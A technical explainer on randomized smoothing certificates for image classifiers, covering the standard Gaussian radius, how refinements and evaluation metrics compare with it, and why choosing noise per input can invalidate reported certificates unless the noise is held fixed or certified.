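# Comparing refined randomized smoothing certificates with the standard Gaussian bound

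## What does the standard Gaussian certificate give, and what can a refinement change?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input do not change a classifier's answer. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, which do well on ordinary images but badly on images that an attacker has altered. Such an alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, can be too small for a person to notice and still make a neural network return the wrong label. Many proposed defenses seemed to work, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Certified defenses, developed in response, come with a proof that, for a given image, no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer.

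Size here means ℓ2 length, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. When those values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps of an 8-bit image, or 100 pixel values by 25 steps each.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the formula for Gaussian noise that is usually used as the baseline. Many later papers report larger certificates. To judge those results, readers need to know what the formula guarantees and which parts of it a refinement can change.

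### Two classifiers and one formula

The method builds a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier, and requires no knowledge of how the base classifier works inside. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, asks the base classifier to label them, and returns the most frequent label. The user fixes the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each input coordinate, in advance and uses the same value for every input. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before.

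Write p_A, the top-class probability, for the chance that the base classifier gives the most frequent label on a random noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is the standard Gaussian bound. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The radius therefore shrinks to zero as the top label's probability p_A falls to 0.5, and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

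The standard certificate holds for any base classifier because it is derived from the worst case. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points centered on it, and a perturbation δ shifts the cloud. Given that a share p_A of the original cloud carries the top label, the worst classifier makes that label's share of the shifted cloud as small as possible. By the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, it does this by taking the top label away from the points that are most common in the shifted cloud relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the top label on the near side and another label on the far side. The top label's share of the shifted cloud is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where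 ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius differently. It applies Φ⁻¹ to the top label's probability at each point and shows that the resulting score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The score starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), so it stays above zero, and the label keeps its majority, within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

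Another version of the certificate also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up label, and its radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, substituting that worst case gives the simpler formula.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and guesses that the most frequent label is the top class. It then draws N fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. N is called the certification budget and is usually 100,000. The copies must be fresh because the label was chosen for being the most frequent in the first batch, so its frequency there would probably overstate its true probability.

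The procedure then uses the count to compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A. This bound is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. The bound is at or below the true p_A with probability at least 1 − α, where the error probability α is typically 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for p_A in the formula and returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. If the first batch gives the wrong label, the procedure will usually abstain, because that label will rarely reach a majority of the fresh copies.

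If σ = 0.5, N = 100,000, α = 0.001 and 99,000 copies receive the guessed label, the observed share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.9890. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.145. The observed share would have given 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%. The flat cut gives the same radius. The top label keeps at least 90% of the shifted cloud after a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 61% after one of length 1.0, and at 1.145 the guaranteed share falls to 50%. If all 100,000 copies had agreed, the radius would have been about 1.9, the largest possible for any classifier with this σ, N and α.

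On 2019 hardware, this sampling took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. Several later papers cut N to 10,000, so published radii are not all based on the same number of samples.

### What "tight" rules out

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) says that proofs before the 2019 formula drew on differential privacy (a theory of how much a noisy computation reveals about its data) and then on Rényi divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Both gave valid radii, but smaller ones than the 2019 formula gives for the same p_A. At that time, a better proof could enlarge every certificate without changing the classifier or the noise.

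Cohen and colleagues showed that for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed class probabilities, but its smoothed version changes its prediction. The flat cut is such a classifier. So with Gaussian noise, no larger ℓ2 radius can be proved from σ and p_A alone. The result is stronger than a limit on the radius, because it rules out certifying even one perturbation outside the ball from this information.

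This describes what p_A implies, not how robust a particular classifier is. For a two-class linear classifier, which divides the inputs by a flat cut, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Other classifiers can be far more robust than their certificates show. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case on the number line, with σ = 1, where the base classifier returns "no" on an interval around zero and "yes" everywhere else. If the interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.61, then at zero "yes" has probability 0.54, and the certified radius is 0.1. But the noisy input is most likely to land in the interval when the original input is at zero, so moving the original input in either direction makes "yes" more likely. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" on the whole line, and its true radius is infinite.

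*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the certificate "black-box" because it depends on the classifier only through the class probability. The method therefore works on any network without modification, but it also gives two classifiers with the same p_A and σ the same radius, no matter how much their real robustness differs.

### Where a larger number can come from

Because the standard Gaussian bound is tight, any reported improvement on σΦ⁻¹(p_A) comes from changing the classifier or the noise, using extra information, improving the statistics, or certifying a region of a different shape.

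Some of the best-known gains come from changing the classifier. Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on images altered to fool its smoothed version, which raised the share of ImageNet images certified at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They state that "we do not provide a new certification method". Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before passing it to a strong off-the-shelf classifier. Their networks were larger than the earlier ones and had seen extra training data. The gain cannot be explained by their sampling budget, which was smaller on ImageNet (N = 10,000) than the 100,000 Cohen and colleagues had used and so put them at a disadvantage. Both groups certified with the 2019 formula, so their results show real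 progress in building classifiers that cope with noise but are not evidence about the bound.

Extra information means knowing something about the base classifier besides p_A, such as a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the classifier's output can change as its input moves. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius from such a cap. The cap excludes the flat cut, whose output jumps abruptly, so the tightness result no longer rules out a larger radius. The cap must itself be proven for that radius to be certified. In their experiments, Delattre and colleagues could only estimate the cap, and they present the resulting curve as an approximation rather than a guarantee.

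Better statistics and more samples bring the lower bound closer to the true p_A without changing the classifier. For example, using the runner-up's probability requires bounding many classes at once, and the simple way is to split α evenly over all of them, 1,000 in the case of ImageNet. In the same paper, Delattre and colleagues merge the unlikely classes into groups and typically split α only three to five ways. One can often calculate the limit of such gains. In the worked example, if p_A is really 0.99, knowing it exactly would raise the radius from 1.145 to at most 1.163.

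A refinement can also change the shape of the certified region. If the noise is stronger on some coordinates than on others, the region is an ellipsoid, longest where the noise is strongest. With noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 on two coordinates and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2, it extends 0.5 along the first and 2.0 along the second. It has the same area as a disc of radius 1.0, but an attacker who can perturb the input in any direction can leave it with a perturbation of only 0.5. When the noise is equal on all coordinates and only p_A is known, the certified region can only be a ball, so a paper that changes the shape must also change the noise or use extra information.

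A controlled comparison varies one of these and keeps the others fixed. A test of a new certificate applies it and the standard bound to the same base classifier under the same noise, with equal N and α, and measures both regions in the same way. A test of a new sampling method keeps the formula and the classifier fixed. The effect of a new kind of noise is harder to isolate, because the noise changes the smoothed classifier, and with it p_A and the accuracy. The base classifier and the budget can stay fixed, but the comparison has to cover the whole test set, since equal values of p_A under different noise do not mean equal robustness.

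The radii also need to be in the same units. Carlini and colleagues halved theirs because their diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, whereas earlier papers used 0 to 1. Resolution affects the radius too. Cohen and colleagues prove that any smoothed classifier can be converted into one for images of twice the width and height that gives the same answers with twice the certified radius. The same visible change has a greater ℓ2 length when it covers four times as many pixels, so the larger radius doesn't mean the classifier is more robust to that change.

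### Scoring a whole test set

Each certified radius applies to one image, so researchers score a method by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, apart from abstentions. Each certificate may be wrong with probability up to α, so the published figure is slightly optimistic. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images, at 99% confidence and α = 0.001. Sampling error from the choice of test images can be larger. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, and at that sample size an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

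Certified accuracy varies with the radius, and the curves of two methods often cross. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) compared their training method with that of Salman and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Their method had higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (59% against 57%) but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). They also reported a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero. Their ACR was 0.556, against 0.538 for the method of Salman and colleagues. ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, because an input with radius 0.6 counts toward certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.6. It became a common way to rank methods, though Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should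 drop it.

Much of the crossing comes from σ. To certify radius r, the base classifier must give the top label with probability above Φ(r/σ). At r = 0.5 that means 98% of noisy copies if σ = 0.25, 84% if σ = 0.5, and 69% if σ = 1.0. More noise lowers the required probability, but it also destroys more of the image, so fewer images reach any given probability. At small radii the required probability is modest even with little noise, so a smaller σ certifies more images. At r = 1.0 the classifier with σ = 0.25 would need 99.997% agreement, which 10,000 samples cannot establish, while σ = 0.5 requires 98% and σ = 1.0 requires 84%.

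*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) isolates this effect by varying only σ, using the same pretrained denoiser and classifier throughout, with N = 10,000 and α = 0.001. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, and its last row gives the highest entry in each column.

| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
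| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Best σ | 86.6 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

That last row is the best-σ curve, which gives the highest certified accuracy that any single noise level reaches at each radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric* recommends reporting it, and it usefully shows how well one can do after choosing a radius to defend. But the curve combines three different smoothed classifiers, and the user has to fix σ before the image arrives. The user therefore cannot get both 86.6% accuracy on clean images and 4.9% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from one system. Choosing σ = 1.0 for the large radii gives 48.0% accuracy on clean images.

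Published tables often have this form, with little emphasis on it. In the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, the clean accuracy beside each entry drops from 82.8% at radius 0.5 to 77.1% at 1.0 and 60.0% at 2.0, so the row describes three different classifiers. Salman and colleagues also plot an upper envelope over all their experiments, which differ in several training settings as well as in σ. Adding candidates can raise an envelope but never lower it, so two best-σ curves are comparable only if both use the same set of noise levels and a similar amount of tuning.

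Sun and colleagues looked for the σ that gives each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius, and found that it varies substantially from image to image. Choosing σ separately for each input might therefore combine the small-radius accuracy of one row with the large-radius accuracy of another. But the argument with the flat cut compares two noise clouds of the same σ, so it does not directly apply when σ changes with the input.

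## When does choosing the noise for each input invalidate the reported radius?

The standard proof assumes the same σ at the original and the perturbed input. A system that chooses σ separately for each input may use two different values. In that case, the reported radius applies to a classifier that uses the original input's σ everywhere, rather than to the system in use.

### A proof about a different classifier

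Suppose a system sets its noise level with a function σ(x). To certify an image x, it computes σ₀ = σ(x), estimates the top-class probability p_A at that noise level, and reports the radius σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A). This radius is valid for the smoothed classifier that uses σ₀ at every input.

Now an attacker submits x + δ. The system has no access to x, so it computes σ₁ = σ(x + δ), adds noise of level σ₁ and takes the vote. If σ₁ differs from σ₀, the system is using a different classifier from the one in the proof, and its answer can differ from the certified one even when δ is well inside the reported radius.

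In several papers from 2020 and 2021, researchers searched for the noise level σ that gives each test image the largest certified radius. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues did this by gradient ascent on σ in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) constructed a two-dimensional case in which the search produces a false certificate.

Their base classifier returns "in" inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and "out" everywhere else. Very few noisy copies of the point (50, 0) land in the disc at any noise level. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) therefore keeps growing with σ, and the search raises σ as far as its settings allow. If it stops at σ = 20, about one copy in 18,000 lands in the disc, so p_A ≈ 0.999945 and the certified radius is about 77. The origin is 50 away, so the certificate guarantees the label "out" there too.

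At the origin, however, the radius shrinks as σ grows, so a search that starts at σ = 0.25 lowers σ. Even at 0.25, 99.97% of the noisy copies stay in the disc, so the system returns "in" and the certificate at (50, 0) is false.

The theorem behind the formula is still correct. A classifier that used σ = 20 everywhere would return "out" on the whole plane, because even at the origin only about one noisy copy in 800 would land inside the disc. A radius of 77 is therefore valid for that classifier. The error is applying that radius to a system that switches to σ = 0.25 near the origin.

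The label a point receives can also depend on the σ at which the search starts. If the search at the origin began with a σ large enough for "out" to win the vote, the search would increase σ there as well, and the system would return the wrong label with a very large radius.

Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat extreme. It proves that the method can issue false certificates, but not that any particular certificate for a real image was false.

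### How much can σ vary in high dimension?

The certificate might still hold if σ changed very little between x and x + δ. To find out how little, Súkeník and colleagues repeated the Neyman–Pearson argument for two Gaussians with different standard deviations, σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ. The worst-case classifier then has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, it gives the other label inside the sphere and the top label outside, and the reverse if σ₁ is larger.

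In high dimensions, such a classifier can tell the two clouds apart almost perfectly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the Gaussian noise added to it has a length of about 55.4σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. A slightly different σ gives a shell of slightly different radius, and the two shells barely overlap.

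For σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the standard bound gives a radius of about 1.55. One classifier with this p_A gives the top label to every point more than 26.6 from x and another label to every closer point. Only 0.1% of the noisy copies fall within that distance when σ = 0.5, but about 96% do when σ = 0.47. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.47 therefore changes the predicted label at x, even if the image has not changed. The value of p_A does not rule out this classifier, so no certificate based on p_A alone can cover a nearby point where the system uses σ = 0.47.

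The general condition for σ₁ < σ₀ depends on the ratio ρ = σ₁/σ₀ and the number of coordinates d. No certificate is possible if

ln(ρ²) + 1 − ρ² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/d.

For ratios close to 1, σ can therefore fall by a fraction of at most about √(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d). This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of d, the number of coordinates. The table gives the smallest ratio that the condition allows. MNIST is a set of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits.

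| Dataset | Coordinates | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Meeting these ratios is necessary but not sufficient, because they apply to perturbations of almost zero length. At larger distances, σ₁ has to be even closer to σ₀. A similar limit applies when σ increases.

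An unconstrained search for the best σ is unlikely to stay within such limits. Súkeník and colleagues say that the search by Alfarra and colleagues used a single noisy copy per step, so its result was partly random and depended on the starting value and the number of steps. They find it hard to believe that the resulting σ stays within 4% across a whole certified ball. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but a certificate requires a proof that σ stays within the limit, and the search does not provide one.

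Súkeník and colleagues require the logarithm of the noise level σ(x) to change by at most κ per unit of distance. If σ₀ is the noise level at x, the noise level at distance a from x lies between σ₀e^(−κa) and σ₀e^(κa). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, because a noise level farther from σ₀ is always harder to certify. The certified radius is the largest distance at which both extremes pass.

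Their main experiments used a κ of 0.01 or 0.02 and based σ(x) on the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, so isolated images received more noise. With κ = 0.01, the noise levels of two images at distance 10 can differ by at most about 10%. For σ to change from 0.25 to 1.0, as it does in the best-σ curve, the images would have to be at least about 139 apart.

They also prove that a radius obtained this way never exceeds σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the same σ₀ and p_A. Any gain must therefore come from using a better σ₀ for each image, which the slow rate severely limits. The method also has numerical problems with images as large as ImageNet's.

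### Certificates that rely on a memory

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the soundness problem in a later version of their paper and added a memory of earlier inputs. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) adapted this memory to a method that chooses a separate noise level for each coordinate of each input, so its certified regions are ellipsoids. They state that without the memory, certification of the overall classifier "is not necessarily sound".

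For each new input, ANCER first computes a label and a certified region in the usual way. It then compares them with every stored entry that has a different label. If the input lies inside one of the stored regions, ANCER abstains. If the input lies outside but the two regions overlap, ANCER replaces the new region with a smaller ball that avoids the stored one. Finally, it stores the input, its label and its region.

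As Súkeník and colleagues describe it, the version by Alfarra and colleagues gives an input inside a stored region the stored label and a radius small enough to fit inside that region. Eiras and colleagues chose to abstain instead because finding the largest ellipsoid inside another ellipsoid is difficult.

In the disc example, the outcome depends on which point arrives first, even with the same base classifier and search. If (50, 0) arrives first, the system stores the label "out" with radius 77. When the origin arrives, the system abstains under ANCER's rule and wrongly returns "out" under the rule of Alfarra and colleagues. If the origin arrives first and its σ is 0.25, the system stores "in" with radius 0.85. When (50, 0) arrives, the system labels it "out" and cuts its radius from 77 to about 49.

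The memory prevents contradictions between stored regions, but its guarantee is weaker than a standard certificate in two ways. First, under ANCER's rule, a perturbed input inside the region of x cannot receive a different label, but it can make the system abstain, so an attacker may still be able to turn a correct answer into no answer. Second, the region protects x only after the system has processed x. An attacked image normally arrives without its original, and if x is not in the memory, the system treats x + δ as a new input and may give it a different label from x.

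Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on order. To compare more fairly with methods that need no memory, they report results in which the system abstains whenever two certified regions overlap, which is stricter than their algorithm's rule. They found few overlaps and no input inside the stored region of another class, so they consider the effect of order almost negligible in their results.

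We can infer little about attacks from that finding, because the test sets contained 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, all unaltered and mostly far apart. An attacker would deliberately submit inputs close to a certified image, where stored regions matter.

Súkeník and colleagues raise the deeper objection that, once the memory provides the guarantee, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is just one arbitrary way to choose how much space to reserve. They describe a trivial method that classifies with very little noise and assigns every image the same radius, small enough that the regions rarely overlap. They estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would be safe for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A standard certificate with σ = 1.0, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 cannot exceed about 3.8, even if every noisy copy receives the same label. The trivial method would therefore beat existing methods on the usual tables,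 although its radii would contain no information about the classifier. So a lack of overlaps on a test set is not evidence that the radii are meaningful.

Such a system also takes longer per input as its memory grows, because it compares every new input with all the stored ones. Eiras and colleagues consider the method best suited to offline use. They suggest using faster search structures and emptying the memory whenever the operator updates the model, but emptying it also ends the protection of every input certified before. If several devices run the same classifier, they have to share one memory, since otherwise an image certified on one phone may have an adversarial example on another.

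A radius from a memory-based method therefore applies to a system with three parts: the base classifier, the search for the noise, and the list of all earlier inputs in order of arrival. It holds for later queries to that same list. A standard certificate depends only on the base classifier and σ, so it holds on any device at any time.

### Can noise computed from the clean input be sound?

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that their form of per-input noise is sound without a memory. Their system, UCAN, gives each coordinate its own noise level, which it can set in several ways. It can use a fixed spatial pattern, with less noise at the center of the image than at the edges, or learn one pattern for a whole dataset. Both options apply the same noise to every input, so the soundness problem does not arise.

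The problem does arise for "certification-wise" noise, where small neural networks take the input and produce a noise level σ and a mean shift μ for every pixel. The shift moves the center of the noise distribution away from the image.

Hong and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee applies to UCAN because the smoothed classifier is the same throughout the certified region. UCAN's networks compute the noise parameters from the clean input x alone, and the certificate assumes these same values for every perturbed version of x. They contrast this with earlier methods, in which the parameters also depended on the perturbation δ, so x and x + δ received different noise. They add that randomized smoothing depends on the clean input in any case, because the certificate uses class probabilities measured there.

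The mathematical part of this is correct if σ(x) and μ(x) stay fixed. Dividing each coordinate of the perturbation by its noise level turns the problem into one with equal noise on all coordinates, so the classifier keeps its answer for every δ whose rescaled length is within the standard radius. The change of variables in the written proof mistakenly multiplies the image by σ(x) along with the noise. The result still follows from the paper's general theorem on fixed noise that differs between coordinates.

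The weak premise is that the system classifies x + δ with σ(x) and μ(x), which the paper's prediction algorithm does not do. The algorithm takes a single input and first generates μ and σ, which the networks compute from that input in the case of certification-wise noise. Given an attacked image x + δ, the algorithm therefore uses σ(x + δ) and μ(x + δ), since no step stores or retrieves the parameters of x.

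The contrast with earlier methods fails for the same reason. ANCER also computes its noise from the input it receives, which during certification is the clean image. Any function of the input alone depends on both x and δ when evaluated at x + δ.

The remark about the clean input is true of the radius but not of the classifier. In standard smoothing, p_A and the radius depend on x, but the smoothed classifier does not. It uses the same σ everywhere, so anyone can run it on x + δ without knowing x. UCAN's theorem defines a separate classifier for each clean image. Each is robust around its own image, but a system that receives only x + δ has no way to select the right one.

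If the classifier could depend on the clean image, large certificates would be easy to obtain, because the theorem does not limit the mean shift μ(x). A network could recognize the clean image as a cat and output the exact shift that turns it into one standard picture of a cat. With that shift held fixed, the base classifier would receive the standard picture plus δ and noise, and almost every cat image would get a large radius. All of the robustness would come from the label encoded in μ(x). UCAN bounds its shifts, which limits the effect in practice, but the soundness argument does not use that bound.

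The argument does hold in one kind of deployment, where the system computes σ(x) and μ(x) before an attacker can alter the image and gives the classifier exactly those values together with x + δ. A camera could do this by running the networks when it takes a picture and digitally signing their output.

Such a camera could usually sign the image itself, which would expose any tampering. Signing only the noise parameters makes sense if the image has to change in transit, for example through compression, because a signature on the image would then no longer match. The camera would also have to be too weak to run the classifier, since otherwise it could sign the label. UCAN's networks have only five layers each, so such a camera is conceivable. The certification-wise radii describe this kind of system, not the published prediction algorithm.

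### Noise that is constant inside the ball

Per-input noise can also be sound without a memory or a trusted sender, because the proof only needs σ to be constant within the certified ball. In 2021, Wang, Zhai and colleagues divided the input space into regions with one noise level each and kept every certified ball inside a single region. But their system created the regions as test inputs arrived, so its answers still depended on the order of the inputs.

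In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues state the condition as a theorem and satisfy it without storing inputs. Suppose σ(x) is constant within distance R_σ of an input x, and the classifier smoothed with this σ everywhere gives the same answer within distance R_c of x. Then the system that chooses σ for each input gives the same answer for every perturbation of x shorter than the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

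To see why, write g(x, s) for the answer at x under noise level s. For such a perturbation δ,

g(x + δ, σ(x + δ)) = g(x + δ, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x)).

The first equality holds because σ does not change within R_σ, and the second is the standard guarantee for a fixed noise level. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

They obtain R_σ by applying randomized smoothing a second time, to the choice of noise level. A separate network, the variance estimator, takes a noisy copy of the image and votes for one of the candidate noise levels, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The estimator's own noise level is the same for all inputs (1.0 in their experiments), so the standard Gaussian bound applies to its choice and gives the radius R_σ. The system then adds noise of the chosen level to fresh copies of the image, classifies them and certifies the label, which gives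 R_c. When a perturbed image arrives, the system runs both stages on that image and doesn't need the clean one.

Suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 for an image, and the lower bound on the share of its votes for that level is 0.80. Then R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.80) ≈ 0.84. If the lower bound on p_A in the second stage is 0.989, then R_c ≈ 1.145. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84. Beyond that distance, an attacker may be able to change the noise level, and the label certificate would then no longer apply.

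Both certificates rely on sampling, so either can be wrong. If the label certificate fails with probability at most α and the noise certificate with probability at most β, the final certificate fails with probability at most α + β, even if the two failures are related. Sun and colleagues allow each certificate a failure probability of 0.0005, half the usual 0.001. In their example with N = 100,000, σ = 1.0 and an observed share of 0.99, this split lowers the label radius from 2.2900 to 2.2877. With an observed share of 0.6, the radius falls from 0.2409 to 0.2401. R_σ also limits the final radius, and this can reduce it far more than the split does.

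The theorem is compatible with the strict limits on varying σ, because those limits apply to two points with different noise levels and all points inside a certified ball share the same level. The noise may jump from 0.25 to 1.0 at the border between two regions, because no certified ball crosses that border. Images close to a border get a small R_σ, and therefore a small final radius.

Sun and colleagues attribute this freedom to their use of the Lipschitz proof by Salman and colleagues in place of the Neyman–Pearson argument. But the Neyman–Pearson argument works just as well here, because it only requires the noise to have the same spread around the original and perturbed inputs, which it does inside the ball.

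### What runs on the perturbed input?

To tell these cases apart, readers can check which fixed procedure, run on the perturbed input, each reported radius describes. They can do this by replacing x with x + δ in every line of the method's prediction algorithm. Each quantity that the certificate treats as constant must then be either set in advance or proven not to change inside the certified region. If the algorithm needs anything else, such as a memory or parameters from a trusted sender, a fair comparison has to mention it as part of the procedure.

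Each entry of a best-σ curve passes this test, but the whole curve fails because it combines several smoothed classifiers. A table that gives each test image the largest radius found over several noise levels also fails, unless the method proves that it would choose the same level for the perturbed image. Without that proof, the table's radii come from different classifiers, and a system that receives only x + δ cannot determine which one to use.

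## What do sound forms of per-input noise gain over a single noise level?

Three methods choose the noise for each input and still certify the system that runs on the perturbed image, without a memory or a trusted sender. Súkeník and colleagues let the noise level change slowly from one input to the next. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try several fixed levels, starting with the largest. Sun and colleagues predict a level and certify the prediction. Soundness brings a different drawback in each case, and most of the disagreement about the gains comes from using different fixed noise levels as the baseline.

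### A noise level that changes slowly

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Súkeník and colleagues compared their distance-based function σ(x) with constant noise levels of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50. It certified more images than constant noise at 0.12 and 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.50.

The clearest improvement was at the largest radii. With a constant σ, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the radius an image gets when the classifier assigns the same label to all its noisy copies. When σ varies, that maximum differs between images, so the drop is more gradual.

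Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Over eight runs on CIFAR-10, the method averaged 85.2% against 85.1% for constant noise at a level of 0.12, 78.0% against 79.2% at 0.25, and 67.3% against 67.4% at 0.50. None of these differences is statistically significant. The method also did not significantly reduce the differences in accuracy between classes, which stronger noise tends to widen.

The adaptive method also used slightly more noise in the comparison, with an average σ on CIFAR-10 that was 5% to 6% above the constant level. Raising the constant level by the same amount would also reach larger radii, and Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge that this would give about the same average radius and clean accuracy as the adaptive method. The adaptive method's remaining advantage is mainly the more gradual drop.

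The poor result at 0.50 is consistent with how the proof works, since it must allow for every noise level σ(x) could take inside the certified ball, and σ(x) can vary more in a larger ball. For CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.01 and p_A = 0.999, a normal approximation gives a loss of radius of about 1% for σ = 0.12, 3% for 0.25 and 8% for 0.50. The gain from the extra noise exceeds this loss at the two lower levels, but not at 0.50.

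In a two-dimensional toy problem, the same function improved both the radii and the clean accuracy over a constant noise level equal to its average. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that it helps less on images because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar the content of two images is. They see limited potential for per-input noise to improve on a constant σ.

### Trying the largest noise level first

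Multi-scale smoothing starts with its largest noise level, for example 1.0. If one label gets more than half the votes at that level, the system returns that label. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

The certificate has to cover two ways a perturbation could change the answer. The perturbation could remove the label's majority at the noise level where the system stopped, or it could give another label a majority at a larger noise level, so that the system stops too early. Suppose that at σ = 1.0 no label has a majority and the strongest wrong label has 30% of the votes, while at σ = 0.5 the correct label has 98%. The votes at σ = 0.5 alone would give a radius of 1.03. But a perturbation of length Φ⁻¹(0.70) ≈ 0.52 might give the wrong label a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is only 0.52.

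Jeong and Shin tested this rule on the denoise-then-classify system of Carlini and colleagues, with N = 10,000. They also finetuned the denoiser (trained it further) so that wrong labels would less often win a confident majority. Their CIFAR-10 results let us separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, and the multi-scale rows use the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

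| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Multi-scale | 80.5 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| Best σ | 89.5 | 59.8 | 31.0 | 14.3 |
| σ = 1.0, finetuned | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| Multi-scale, finetuned | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| Best σ, finetuned | 90.3 | 61.9 | 32.5 | 16.1 |

Compared with a fixed σ = 1.0, adapting the noise with the multi-scale rule adds 32 points of clean accuracy without finetuning and loses almost no certified accuracy at large radii. The loss is small because the system starts with the σ = 1.0 classifier and keeps its certificate whenever that classifier finds a majority.

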